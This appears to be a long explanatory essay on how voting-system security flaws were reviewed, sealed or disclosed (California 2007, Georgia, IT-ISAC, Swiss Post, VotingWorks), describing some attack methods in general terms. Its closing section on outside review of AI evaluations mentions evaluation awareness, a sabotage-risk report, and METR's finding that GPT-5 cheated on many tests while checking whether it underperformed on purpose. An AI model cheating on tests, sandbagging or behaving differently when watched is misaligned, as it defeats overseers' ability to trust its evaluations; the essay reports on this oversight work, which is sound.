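California released its findings in stages over one week in 2007, and the vendors had to answer before all of them were out. According to CACEO, Bowen told county officials on July 18 that she would publish the reports on July 27 and hold a public hearing on July 30. On July 27 she released only the red team and accessibility reports. The source code reports followed on August 2, three days after the hearing, and Blaze noted that day that the documentation reports were still missing. Bowen announced her decisions late on August 3.

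Diebold's representative said at the hearing that the company had received the red team's report on Friday, so it had one weekend to prepare a reply. The public could send written comments until August 1, the day before the source code reports appeared.

### A hearing on part of the evidence

Emily Levy, an activist who spoke against the machines at the hearing, took detailed notes for The Brad Blog. Wagner would have presented the source code findings, but he did not speak because they were not yet public. One of Bowen's officials asked Bishop which attacks affected a single machine and which affected many, an important question for counties. Bishop said he could not answer without discussing unpublished findings. The source code reports, released three days later, described attacks that could spread from one machine to all the others.

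The missing reports also led to mistaken criticism. Eighteen people had just spent weeks reviewing the source code, but Steve Weir, president of the association of county election officials, said that if nobody had reviewed it, the state had missed an opportunity and created "a public policy blunder". Another county official, Ann Barnett, called the situation a catch-22 because counties had to respond to the findings without the details they needed. She still agreed that the state should withhold those details.

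In Freedom to Tinker's *Where are the California E-Voting Reports?*, Felten complained that newspapers were treating the partial results as the whole study, which he thought vendors and some county officials had encouraged. Bowen's office said it was checking the remaining reports for security-sensitive information. Felten doubted this because the teams had already moved such details into a private appendix and could judge the danger better than the office's lawyers. He suspected that Bowen feared the reports' political effect, but he offered no evidence, and the reports came out soon afterwards. Still, the delay gave vendors six days to suggest that the red teams had succeeded only because they knew the machines' secrets.

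### Knowledge an attacker would not have

All three companies made that argument and called the reviewers' access "unfettered". Diebold Election Systems' president, Dave Byrd, complained that Bowen's "team of hackers" had received the equipment, source code and all other security information the company had supplied. The Sacramento Bee reported that vendors also objected to the state giving testers access cards with secret codes that election officials normally protect. Weir said it was "like giving a burglar the keys to your house". Millican (2007) collected such statements, along with Bishop's replies on National Public Radio, in *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting* for the advocacy group Media Matters. Bishop pointed out that information circulates freely and that people had sold voting machines on eBay.

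In its written response to the hearing, the vendor Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) conceded much of this, agreeing that red team attackers should know the system so that they could simulate a patient or well-resourced attacker.

Blaze could give a stronger reply once the source code reports were public. If the red teams had succeeded only because of inside knowledge, the code should have contained defences that would stop attackers without it. His team had found that the defences did not work. Blaze wrote that the red teams had not "somehow 'cheated'". A password scheme that adds the same three letters every time is weak even if the attacker has to work out the letters. MicroSolved's tests in Ohio later that year support him, since the company found many vulnerabilities without any source code.

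Vendors also stressed that the experts had worked for weeks in a laboratory. But Bishop told the hearing that some of the attacks, though hard to devise, took very little expertise to carry out. Bishop and Wagner wrote that on some systems a voter casting a ballot could plant malicious software in less than a minute.

Ohio's tests on real machines weakened a similar argument from Hart. In the statement by Hart InterCivic (2007), chief technology officer Neil McClure argued that attaching a device to Hart's equipment and getting past the physical safeguards would take time and skill, which made extra electronic ballots much less likely than stolen paper ones. The Penn State team then wrote its ghost-voting program for Hart's machines in slightly over two hours. That undercuts McClure's point about skill more than his point about physical safeguards, because an attacker would still have to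 plug a computer into the controller without a poll worker noticing.

McClure also said that Hart's system stored three copies of each vote, and that an attacker would have to change all three identically, along with the paper record. This protects against someone who alters stored votes. It does little against false votes entered at the start, as in ghost voting, because the machine then makes three matching copies and a paper record of them.

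### County safeguards

The vendors' best objection was that the tests had left out the people and procedures that protect an election. Sequoia complained that the red team had faced no "Blue Team" defending the machines as a county would. It compared the tests to attacking a bank vault after removing the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. Conny McCormack, who ran elections in Los Angeles County, made almost the same comparison.

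Sequoia suggested that the red team should have attacked a simulated county that had prepared its equipment according to law. That would have been a useful test. Bishop gave three reasons for not studying procedures: each of the state's 58 counties had its own, the teams had no time, and procedures sometimes fail. The first two are practical reasons for the omission, but they don't show whether the procedures would have prevented the attacks.

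A study of one county was feasible, because Bishop had just taken part in one. In *An Analysis of the Hart Intercivic DAU eSlate*, Proebstel, Riddle and colleagues (2007) examined Hart's machine under Yolo County's procedures. They described several potential attacks and showed how election officials could block or mitigate them. Yolo's elected clerk, Freddie Oakley, co-wrote the paper. At the July hearing, she compared the state's review to a medical check-up after age 50.

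Most of the other county officials who spoke were critical, with some reason. The California State Association of Counties (2007) wrote to Bowen that she had left county election officials out despite multiple requests. Officials also complained that the review had not estimated how likely an attack was or compared the machines with paper ballots, which people can also steal or forge. The red teams had chosen not to estimate likelihood, so counties had no help deciding which problems to deal with first.

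Sequoia claimed that, with paper records and proper audits, none of the attacks could succeed. Its answer seems right for one attack, in which a voter could reach behind the machine and press a yellow button in a certain pattern to vote more than once. A county could guard against this by disabling the button in the software, sealing it, or turning the machine so that poll workers could see the back.

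For many of the others, Sequoia relied on seals, which it said nobody could remove without leaving evidence. The red team had just got past the seals that Sequoia's own representatives had applied. Seals also work only if someone checks them, and Michelle Gabriel, a county resident at the hearing, cited two poll workers who had testified that their training did not teach them to do so.

The paper records offered more protection, but less than Sequoia claimed. Blaze told Gould (2007) in the interview *Voting Machines "Fatally Flawed"* that California's hand count of 1 percent of precincts would probably catch a fault shared by every machine but not tampering aimed at a few places. If an attacker tampered with ten precincts in a large county, a random 1 percent count would miss all ten about nine times out of ten.

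A corrupted machine could also print the voter's real choices, then print "cancelled" below them and add other names. Sequoia replied that voters would notice. Lowell Finley, Bowen's assistant secretary of state, asked the company's representative about a videotape of Sequoia's printers in use in Nevada in 2004. The representative knew of the tape but, in answer to Finley's next question, said he did not know that California election officials had agreed that a significant number of voters did not look at the printed record.

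Blaze argued more broadly in the interview that counties had designed their procedures assuming the machines provided some security. If the machines provided none, security depended entirely on the procedures. A county might rely on thousands of temporary workers with a few hours of training, some of whom kept the machines at home the night before the election.

### Newer versions

Diebold said the state had tested an old version of its system, and that a newer one had federal approval but not yet California's. A panel member asked how different the results would have been with the newer version. The company's representative, Rob Norcross, who was filling in for a colleague, said, "Personally, I'm not sure." He added that Diebold had already dealt with many of the findings because they resembled those of an earlier investigation.

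Sequoia Voting Systems responded more specifically, saying that the current federally certified version of WinEDS encrypted all passwords and that version 4.0, then still in federal testing, controlled access to the database in a completely new way. It said a later system would replace the fixed keys in its touch-screen machines, and it defended the existing keys by saying that federal standards allowed them.

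In these answers, the vendors largely conceded that the reviewers were right about the software California was using. The vendors may have been right about their newer software, but a review of the old version couldn't show whether they were. Officials had reason to wait for evidence, because Diebold had previously claimed to have fixed flaws that later reviewers found again.

The registrar of Trinity County, reading the same reports, feared that fixing the reported flaws would not be enough, because the testers had said they would have found more with more time.

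### The decisions of August 3

Bowen announced her decisions minutes before the legal deadline, according to EFF. She withdrew approval from all three reviewed systems and immediately restored it with conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that she used this two-step procedure mainly to put every rule for a system in one document. The results differed by type of equipment.

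| Equipment | Decision |
|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia touch-screen machines | Early voting, plus one machine per polling place on election day for voters with disabilities; officials must count every vote on them by hand |
| Hart electronic voting machines | No limit on numbers; stricter security and audits |
| Diebold, Hart and Sequoia optical scanners | Continued use; stricter security and audits |
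| Hart's older version 6.1 | Approval ended at Hart's own request |
| ES&S InkaVote Plus | Approval withdrawn until a review |

Before the February primary, counties had to reinstall the software on all the equipment from certified copies. The conditions banned modems and wireless connections and required counties to block unneeded ports and count more ballots by hand in close races. If a Diebold or Sequoia machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and check all its votes by hand. Diebold and Sequoia had to pay for the additional audits.

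Many of these conditions made mandatory the safeguards that vendors had cited in their defence. Sequoia had told the hearing that seals, isolated computers and audits would stop the attacks, and Bowen now required such measures everywhere. But she did not accept that they made touch-screen machines safe enough for most voters to use. She preferred scanners because voters could understand them more easily and officials could audit them, even though the reviewers had also found flaws in the scanners.

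According to EFF, one condition required officials to reset default passwords and encryption keys before each election, but counties could not change most of Sequoia's keys. Blaze called the limit on touch-screen machines and the full hand count "very sensible", but he was less confident that they would make an election secure.

Bowen pointed out that at least two-thirds of the 8.9 million people who voted in November 2006 had already used paper ballots. But a county that had bought touch-screen machines for all its polling places now had six months to replace most of them. Lawrence (2007) reported in *Calif. tightens voting machine standards* that Hart had issued a news release defending its equipment and promising to comply.

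San Diego County's registrar, Deborah Seiler, a former Diebold sales representative, had warned at the hearing that Bowen might restrict the systems the university had tested and leave worse ones unrestricted. Vendors had kept four systems out of the review by saying that no California county would use them after January 1, 2008, according to Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review*. This protected California's voters if the systems went out of use, but it also let a vendor avoid a public report on a product that other states might still be using.

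### What delay cost ES&S

ES&S intended for Los Angeles County to keep using InkaVote Plus, so the company could not take that option. The system was mainly paper-based. Voters marked ballots with ink, and a machine at the polling place warned them if they had chosen too many candidates. An attached audio unit let voters with disabilities print a ballot.

ES&S missed California's deadline to submit its voting system for review, according to the Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. On March 26, 2007, Secretary of State Bowen gave the company 30 days to supply the system, its source code and payment for the review. She repeated the demand three times in May and June. ES&S agreed on June 25 and delivered the last items the next day, with 24 days of the university's review left. Techdirt's *E-Voting Company Agrees To Let California See Its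 Source Code* (2007) reported that the agreement came with "angry threats".

After Bowen withdrew approval in August, she hired a consulting firm to arrange a new review, and the firm gave the work to atsec, a commercial testing company. The public version of atsec's *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007), which covers tests on October 2–7, is 12 pages long. A member of the Hart code team who had no part in the new review wrote in Freedom to Tinker's *Latest voting system analysis from California* (2007) that atsec had apparently compressed its analysis into an "impossible" two weeks, and that the public could read only the main points.

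The testers still found serious flaws. They removed the machine's seals with household chemicals and could replace them without detection. They also forged the disc that loaded the ballot onto the machine, and used it to turn off the warning for voters who selected too many choices. The same method could have changed vote totals in a part of the software that Los Angeles did not use.

Bowen held a hearing on November 26 and restored the system's approval on January 2, 2008, 34 days before the presidential primary. She approved it only as Los Angeles County and the city used it, and the machine could not record or count official votes. ES&S had 15 days to submit several security plans, including one to stop a virus from spreading through the equipment.

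The withdrawal never kept InkaVote out of an election, because by law it could not affect any election within six months, and Bowen reversed it before that period ended. ES&S also got a shorter review and much shorter public reports than the vendors that had cooperated sooner. There is no evidence that ES&S delayed for this purpose, and an earlier review might have led to much the same decision, because InkaVote left paper ballots that officials could recount.

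Refusing altogether would have hurt the company much more, since Los Angeles County could not have used InkaVote in the primary. Bowen's power over certification was enough to make ES&S cooperate, but not on time. She could have insisted on a review as long as the university's, but the system might then have missed the primary. Much of the harm would have fallen on the county, which used the system to meet the federal requirement for disabled access.

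ES&S had other disputes with California. In August 2007 Bowen called a hearing on whether the company had sold the state uncertified equipment, as The Brad Blog (2007) reported. In December she added conditions for its optical scanners, which could lose votes if officials did not calibrate them precisely. In March 2008 the state refused to certify more of its machines after another critical review, according to Techdirt's *California Reviews… And Decertifies… More ES&S E-Voting Machines* (2008). But these disputes concerned other equipment and its defects, so they do not show what consequences ES&S faced for the InkaVote delay.

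### What vendors repaired

The review led to new rules for counties within a week, but changes to the software took much longer. Sequoia told the hearing that it was entering "the few system vulnerabilities found" into its process for correcting faults. California approved Sequoia's version 4.0 in October 2008, which is some evidence of repair, though it was the company that described the version's security as improved.

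Alameda and San Francisco counties kept using the version that the university had reviewed, combined with version 4.0, and the California Secretary of State approved further extensions of that arrangement in February 2013. The state also kept its approval of the Diebold system, with revised conditions. Approval for both ended on August 27, 2019, twelve years after the review, when the state withdrew certification from every system not tested to its newer standards. In *Notice of Withdrawal of Certification and Conditional Approval of Voting Systems*, Lapsley (2019) cited obsolete components and operating systems that their makers no longer supported, and did not mention the flaws found in 2007.

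That same year, the organisers of the Voting Village at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, reported that many of the old flaws were still present in voting machines. Two of the organisers, Blaze and Hursti, had helped find some of those flaws. The report concerned machines collected for the event, so it does not establish how many counties still had the same weaknesses. But it is strong evidence that publication alone had not made vendors fix the flaws.

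Even willing vendors had difficulty fixing their systems, because the fixed systems had to be recertified and some products needed a complete redesign. Vendors also had less reason to pay for a redesign once the state had approved the existing product with conditions that counties had to carry out.

### Whether the reports helped attackers

Vendors had long argued that publishing flaws would help attackers more than defenders. California's timetable created a real risk because the withdrawals could not affect elections before February 3, 2008. Counties could legally keep using the machines for six months while anyone could read about their flaws. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that this gave would-be tamperers time to study the reports. The reviewers had tried to limit the danger, and Bishop and Wagner wrote that they had avoided giving attackers a "road map".

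No one is publicly known to have used the California or Ohio reports to attack an election. How much this proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. A defender of electronic voting, quoted on Freedom to Tinker, argued that if people were trying to hack elections, there would be evidence of failed attempts. The blogger replied that the lack of evidence was meaningless, because the machines' poor security had made votes easier to manipulate than ever.

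The defender's argument is stronger for California after February 2008, because officials there had to count every vote on the Diebold and Sequoia touch-screen machines by hand. That count should have revealed any tampering that changed only the electronic totals. The argument is weaker for places where nobody compared the totals with paper. In November 2007, only 16 states required officials to audit paper records that voters had been able to check.

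## Sealed reports, coordinated disclosure and published code as alternatives

Since the reviews of 2007 and 2008, courts, vendors and governments have handled the conflict between secrecy and publication in other ways. A federal court in Georgia kept an entire report secret for almost two years. Three American vendors let hackers test their machines without a nondisclosure agreement, and Swiss law required the code of a new internet voting system to be public.

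### Georgia's sealed report

Georgia used Diebold touch-screen machines statewide until the end of 2019, twelve years after California's reviewers showed how to infect the same models with malicious software. The state never patched the machines, according to Halderman (2023). J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, worked on the California review and later became an expert for voters and activists who had been suing Georgia since 2017.

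Judge Amy Totenberg ordered Georgia to replace the machines by the beginning of 2020. The state chose Dominion's ImageCast X, a touch-screen computer that prints a marked ballot for a separate scanner to count. The plaintiffs continued their lawsuit because voters still had to rely on a computer to record their choices.

In September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs test the equipment under a protective order and constant video monitoring. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University received a touch-screen machine, a scanner, and the cards and passwords that poll workers use. In about 12 person-weeks they found flaws in almost every part of the machine that an attacker could reach.

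The worst flaw involved the files that describe the ballot, which election workers copy from the county's central computer to every machine on USB sticks. Someone who had broken into the central computer could alter these files to install software on every ImageCast X in the county without going near one. Each printed ballot showed the votes as text and as a QR code, but the scanner counted only the QR code, which voters can't read.

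Halderman gives these dates for what happened next:

- **July 1, 2021.** The experts file their 96-page report under seal, and the state's lawyers receive it.
- **December 2021.** The court tells the parties to share the report with Dominion.
- **February 2022.** The court lets the experts send it to CISA, the federal agency responsible for election security.
- **June 3, 2022.** CISA confirms the flaws in a public advisory that lists nine of them.
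- **October 2022.** Dominion's updated software enters federal testing.
- **March 16, 2023.** The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies the update.
- **June 14, 2023.** The report becomes public with a few redactions.

The seal accounts for only a small part of the delay in fixing the machines. Dominion waited five months for the report, then took about ten months to submit an update, and federal testing took another five. The longest delay came from Georgia, whose Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, announced that the state would not install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election, almost 20 months after certification.

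In the meantime, Georgia planned to check in each county that nobody had changed the software. Halderman, the plaintiffs' expert, objected that such a check could at best confirm that a machine was running the flawed version, and that malicious software could evade it.

The seal did more harm outside Georgia. Election officials in the parts of 16 other states that used the ImageCast X had only CISA's advisory, which contained few details, but lawyers on both sides of Dominion's defamation suit against Fox News had read the whole report.

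The public also could not judge Dominion's rebuttal. In March 2022 the company hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to respond to the report. MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible", but it had no access to the equipment or software and assumed that officials strictly controlled access to them. But insiders in at least one Georgia county had repeatedly let unauthorised people use the equipment in early 2021, and those people had copied the software and distributed it widely.

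### The argument over unsealing

On May 12, 2023, fifteen computer security experts, including Appel, Schneier, Wagner, McDaniel and Jones, asked the court to release the Halderman report, which none of them had read (Freedom to Tinker, *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2023).

They argued that secrecy no longer protected anyone, because others could find the same flaws Halderman had found and dozens of people had already read his report. They also warned that a leak just before the 2024 election could become a political weapon. Dominion had had more than 500 days to respond. Researchers in the software industry normally publish about 90 days after telling the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had published 1,791 disclosures after 90 days and delayed only six further, for at most 216 days. The Georgia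 report had been secret for 713 days when the court released it.

The danger of helping attackers was a good reason to seal the report in July 2021, when Dominion had not seen it and no repair existed. That reason was weaker by 2023, but it still had some force because Raffensperger's decision meant Georgia would hold a presidential election on machines with publicly documented flaws. Even an attacker who could have found the flaws alone would save time by reading about them.

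Careful redaction was a better response to that danger than continued secrecy. By then nobody in the case was defending the seal, and the plaintiffs, Raffensperger, Dominion and CISA had all asked for the report's release. Halderman and Springall proposed the redactions to withhold technical details useful to attackers, whereas in New Jersey the vendor had asked for redactions to protect its trade secrets.

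The experts also pointed out in their statement that publication was not Halderman's decision, because he had written the report under the court's protective order. He could not warn other states through CISA until the court agreed, seven months after he finished the report.

### Testing without a nondisclosure agreement

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. Voting-machine vendors adopted the practice late. In August 2018, several of them formed an elections group within IT-ISAC, an industry group whose members share information about security threats. They chose coordinated disclosure as the elections group's main goal that October and published their first disclosure policies in August 2020.

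The group held its first joint test, the Election Security Research Forum, on September 18–20, 2023, at a MITRE laboratory. IT-ISAC's *ESRF Event Report* (2024) describes it as the first time voting vendors had given researchers full access to modern equipment on these terms. ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn brought ballot scanners, ballot-marking machines and electronic poll books in configurations that had not yet been used in an election.

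An advisory board of security and election specialists chose the researchers, some of whom had tested voting machines at DEF CON. The board did not invite anyone who had been involved in litigation related to voting-technology companies, because of possible conflicts of interest. That rule seems to exclude Halderman and Appel, two of the most experienced people in the field.

The researchers had a day and a half with the machines. They started without passwords, and some vendors later gave them more access so they could imitate a dishonest insider. The event report describes access to equipment and does not mention source code. Halderman and Springall spent about 12 person-weeks on one state's equipment, so a day and a half was closer to a brief test than a full examination. The organisers acknowledged that a well-funded attacker would have more time.

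The publication terms were much better than those ES&S had demanded in Florida in 2006. The researchers signed a form with the ground rules instead of a nondisclosure agreement, and the vendors promised not to take legal action against anyone who followed their disclosure policies. Researchers could publish a flaw once the vendor had fixed it or a set period had passed.

Some of the policies let a vendor ask a researcher to keep quiet even after 120 days if the vendor had not yet released a repair. IT-ISAC explained that certification can delay repairs to voting machines and called the matter open for discussion. The explanation is fair, but this exception removes the deadline precisely when a vendor is slow. A commissioning body that accepts the exception could at least add a final date.

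IT-ISAC published few details of the results. It called the event "unquestionably a success" at building a framework for cooperation, but its report does not give the number of flaws the researchers found. The report refers readers to statements by the three vendors, so the main public account of the findings came from the companies whose systems were tested. In May 2024 the organisers hoped to hold a larger event in 2025, with more companies and some election officials.

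The timing was the best part of the design because a vendor that learns of a flaw before certification can repair it without recalling machines or asking counties to change software before an election. In Swiss Post's *Discussion about responsible disclosure definition*, from January 2021, Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer who has found flaws in several voting systems, thought that timing should also determine how long researchers keep quiet.

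Teague argued that if an election is less than 90 days away and the system is not yet running, a researcher may have a strong obligation to warn people publicly not to use it. She would not sign a 90-day confidentiality agreement so close to an election. If voting had already begun, she saw no good solution, because candidates and voters need to know about the flaw, but telling them would also inform attackers. Another researcher asked why a vendor needed 90 days to patch a product that nobody had used yet.

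### Switzerland's published code

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offers an internet voting system. Each voter receives a sheet by mail with a secret code for every possible answer. After voting, the voter checks that the code on the screen matches the one on paper. Four cantons had used an early version, sVote 1.0, since 2016. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed version 2.1, built by the Barcelona company Scytl, for up to 100 percent of a canton's voters.

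A system on that scale had to meet stricter rules. It needed mathematical proofs that the servers had counted the votes correctly, and Swiss Post had to publish the source code. The Federal Chancellery's ordinance let anyone examine the code and publish studies of it.

Swiss Post put the code online in early 2019, but only for people who registered and accepted its terms. According to a summary of the terms in Open Privacy's *sVote*, a public copy of the code, users could not share the code, had to report flaws confidentially, and had to consult Swiss Post before publishing findings. Haines, Lewis and colleagues call the terms a nondisclosure agreement in *How not to prove your election outcome*. Swiss Post denied this, according to Packt Hub.

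The full terms prohibited publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last communication about it with the code's owners. California's 45-day limit had run from the final report, but under the Swiss wording the company could apparently restart the waiting period by sending another message.

Copies of the code soon circulated on the internet. Thomas Haines, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague used those copies without accepting the terms. On February 22, Scytl (2019) announced that it would answer only comments made through the official channel. It dismissed the outside criticism as based mainly on misunderstandings and said that nobody had found a vulnerability in the cryptographic protocols. The Swiss government confirmed such a vulnerability within three weeks.

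### Proofs that passed when the votes were wrong

The flaw was in the step that keeps votes anonymous. Several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the encrypted votes so that nobody can trace a vote to a voter. Each server must prove that the votes it passed on are the ones it received. The proof works only if nobody knows certain mathematical relations between the numbers used in it. sVote provided no evidence of how those numbers had been chosen. A dishonest server that knew the relations could therefore replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

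Haines and his co-authors found another mistake in a proof made by the voter's own computer. The computer had to show that F was a number E raised to a secret power k, without revealing k. It first committed to a random value B, then received an unpredictable challenge c and calculated a response z. The verifier checked that E^z equalled B × F^c. This check is convincing only if the computer chooses E before it learns c.

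sVote calculated c from the other values but left E out of the calculation. A malicious program could therefore calculate c first and then choose an E that satisfied the equation, even if F was not E^k. The program could use this trick to submit a meaningless vote while the voter saw the correct code on the screen. The system would discover that the vote was invalid only when it decrypted the votes.

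A document on the system's security contained an apparently correct version of a related proof, but the specification and the code used a different one. A reviewer who read only that document would have missed the problem.

IPC's *error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019), a repost of Swiss Post's statement, stressed that an attacker exploiting the shuffling flaw would need control of the company's secured computers and help from several insiders. This defence is weak because the proofs were meant to expose dishonest insiders. The ordinance required them to work as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

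Swiss Post also admitted that the flaw had been identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. In March 2019 Swiss Post asked for a complete correction, and Scytl made it immediately. Publicity apparently prompted the full correction within days, two years after the flaw was first identified.

Swiss Post was running a public hacking test at the same time, from February 25 to March 24. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that nobody broke into the electronic ballot box, but comments on the published code revealed critical errors. The system would have seemed to pass if Switzerland had relied on the hacking test alone. Swiss Post withdrew it from the votes of May 19.

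The findings also affected New South Wales, which used software from the same vendor but had no rule comparable to Switzerland's on publishing the code. According to Open Privacy, the Canadian research group where Lewis worked, the state installed an emergency patch in the middle of its election.

### The Swiss terms today

In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (March 2019), the Swiss Federal Chancellery told Swiss Post to review its conditions for access to the code. Swiss Post bought the rights to the code from Scytl in 2020, took over its development, and has published the system's security-related parts since 2021.

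Under the current terms in Swiss Post's *FAQ*, anyone can read the code without registering, and can compile, modify and share it. Researchers may publish their findings, but if Swiss Post rates a flaw high or critical, they must first wait up to 90 days while it analyses the report and consults the cantons. Swiss Post keeps its copyright and patent rights.

Swiss Post also pays for confirmed flaws, from €100 up to €230,000 for a way to manipulate votes undetected. *Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026) reports that it had paid about €246,000 in total by July 2026. That month's public hacking test brought 85 reports, of which the company confirmed six and rated one as high severity. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) explains that this flaw could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes. The company paid about 38,000 francs for the six.

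Dauner, a spokesman for Swiss Post, says that nobody has found a critical flaw in the system. His statement is better evidence than a vendor's assurance about secret code, since outsiders can check the code. But Swiss Post decides how serious each flaw is.

An open programme also attracts many reports that aren't useful. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) covers a three-month period in which the company received 103 reports and paid out €4,500. By the time of the update, Swiss Post had rejected 84 of the reports and was still reviewing 14. The other five had pointed to useful improvements in the source code.

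Publishing code does not ensure that qualified people will read it, so the Swiss government also commissions examinations. Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022), in *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, found that clearer documentation had exposed many problems already present in earlier versions. Three of the people who had bypassed the access terms in 2019 were by then reviewing the system for the public. In December 2024 the Federal Chancellery assigned experts another round of examinations and planned to publish all their reports in January 2026.

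### VotingWorks

VotingWorks, a nonprofit American vendor, publishes all its code, though no law requires it to. Its founder, Ben Adida, argues that this is safer because outsiders can point out flaws. Other vendors give their code to the testing laboratories but do not publish it, for fear of exposing vulnerabilities, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks’ publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025). Anyone can suggest a change to the VotingWorks code, but only its staff can make one, and the Election Assistance Commission must review each change before customers can use it.

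In March 2025, VotingWorks had contracts with five Mississippi counties and with at least 40 towns and two cities in New Hampshire. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission approved the laboratory's test report on VxSuite 4.0 on August 27, 2026 (*Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report*, 2026). On September 28, VotingWorks (2026) announced that VxSuite was the first open-source voting system to receive federal certification.

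Three weeks later, critics told a New Hampshire state commission that each of the state's ballot-counting machines was a "black box". WZID's *Ballot Law Commission weighs concerns over New Hampshire’s voting machines* (2026) reported that one of them wanted officials to be able to look inside the machines. VotingWorks had supplied some of those machines, and its code was already online. Published code does not satisfy people who doubt that the machine in their town runs it. The reviewers in California and Ohio also could not confirm that the machines they studied ran the code they reviewed.

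### Whether to sign at all

Some experts think nobody should sign a nondisclosure agreement to examine voting software. Neal McBurnett's position paper *Disclosure of Software for Voting Systems* (2003) argues that such agreements could suppress the open discussion that disclosure is meant to produce. McBurnett wanted a law requiring vendors to publish everything needed to build a working system, while letting them keep the exclusive right to sell it.

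McBurnett pointed out that closed reviews had already missed major flaws in certified systems. They also left dishonest insiders with access to the code while shutting out most of the people who might find their tampering. He compared these reviews with the public competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard, in which experts from around the world spent years attacking the proposed designs.

The Georgia case supports his position, since Halderman had to keep quiet about flaws in machines that other states were using. The Swiss case does too. The people who found the flaws there had not accepted the terms, but they still took their findings to the Federal Chancellery and Swiss Post and agreed with them on a timetable for publication. A researcher who refuses a vendor's terms can still give the vendor time for a repair.

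An expert who refuses to sign a nondisclosure agreement may never see the code. Haines and his colleagues could refuse because copies were online and Swiss law protected their right to publish. The Johns Hopkins group had a copy of Diebold's code in 2003 because the company had been careless. The experts who read Sequoia's code for California had no such copy, and no law required the company to publish it. If they had refused to sign, voters would probably not have learned about Sequoia's fixed keys in 2007. The vendors at the IT-ISAC event did not use nondisclosure agreements, but they apparently showed the researchers only machines, not source code.

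A state that can't recruit independent experts might also hire a company that accepts the vendor's terms and hopes for more work. The state could still announce that the system had passed a review.

Refusing to sign therefore works best as a way to bargain for better terms. In New Jersey, the experts could reject the court's first terms because the plaintiffs needed their help and the judge could change her order. An expert whom the state can easily replace has less influence, unless others refuse too. A reasonable rule is to sign an agreement that protects the code and sets a publication date, and to refuse one that lets the vendor decide whether the findings are published.

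### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Who can check the result | How soon flaws can be fixed | What the vendor keeps secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review with a public report (California, 2007) | The public can follow the reasoning; only people with the code can check it fully | New rules for counties within a week; software took more than a year | Source code and the confidential annex |
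| Sealed report (Georgia, 2021–23) | The court and the parties, later Dominion and CISA; the public after 23 months | Certified update after 20 months; Georgia postponed installation until after November 2024 | All findings at first; after release, its software and a few redacted details |
| Coordinated disclosure (IT-ISAC, 2023) | The researchers and vendors; the public sees what they publish | Before the machines go into use, if the vendor acts in time | Apparently its source code; some unrepaired flaws beyond 120 days |
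| Published code (Swiss Post, since 2021) | Anyone with the skill | As soon as the company repairs them | Reports of serious flaws, for up to 90 days |
| Published code (VotingWorks) | Anyone with the skill | After a repair and federal review | None of its code |

A government is in the best position to require published code when it is about to buy a new system, because vendors want the contract and have not yet built a business on secrecy. It should also pay experts to read the code. Switzerland does both, and its law gives researchers the right to publish.

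Coordinated disclosure works well when the product is not yet in use and the vendor can fix it quickly. It works badly just before an election, or when the vendor can delay publication indefinitely. It is also a poor substitute for a full review when researchers have only a day or two and no source code.

When voting machines are already in use and the vendor will not publish the code, a confidential review with a guaranteed public report is usually the best available choice. The government needs a way to compel access, as California had through certification, and reviewers good enough to insist on publication.

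Sealing a whole report is hard to justify except for a short period while the vendor and the affected election offices prepare a response. The court should send them the report at once and set the release date when it imposes the seal.

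## How outside reviewers now examine withheld AI evaluation material

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. They usually publish a summary of these evaluations but withhold some of the tests, data and results. In 2025 and 2026 several companies let outside reviewers see part of the withheld material in confidence. The best-documented reviews are by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

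### Why developers withhold evaluation material

Some test material is dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer needs realistic questions and correct answers to compare with the model's. Publishing the questions, the correct answers, or a model's successful answers could help people trying to make such a weapon.

Other tests are harmless but stop working once they are public. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a later model's training data may include the questions and answers, letting it score well from memory. Tests of behaviour can also fail because of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model trained on text about a test is presumably more likely to recognise it.

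Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company, which makes the Claude models, cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic seems to withhold much of its material for commercial reasons. It cut five passages from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), which read the passages, Anthropic labelled four of the cuts intellectual property and one public safety.

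These reasons justify secrecy for different lengths of time. A developer can release a test when it stops using it, and a training method loses much of its commercial value once competitors have caught up, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. None of these is a good reason to refuse access to a reviewer who can keep a secret, because the harm comes from wider circulation.

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so reviewers need safeguards. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. They cannot tell other colleagues which developer they are working with. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the researchers' work.

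### What reviewers have seen

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, using another AI system to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out while it worked. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and find many cases of cheating on the tests.

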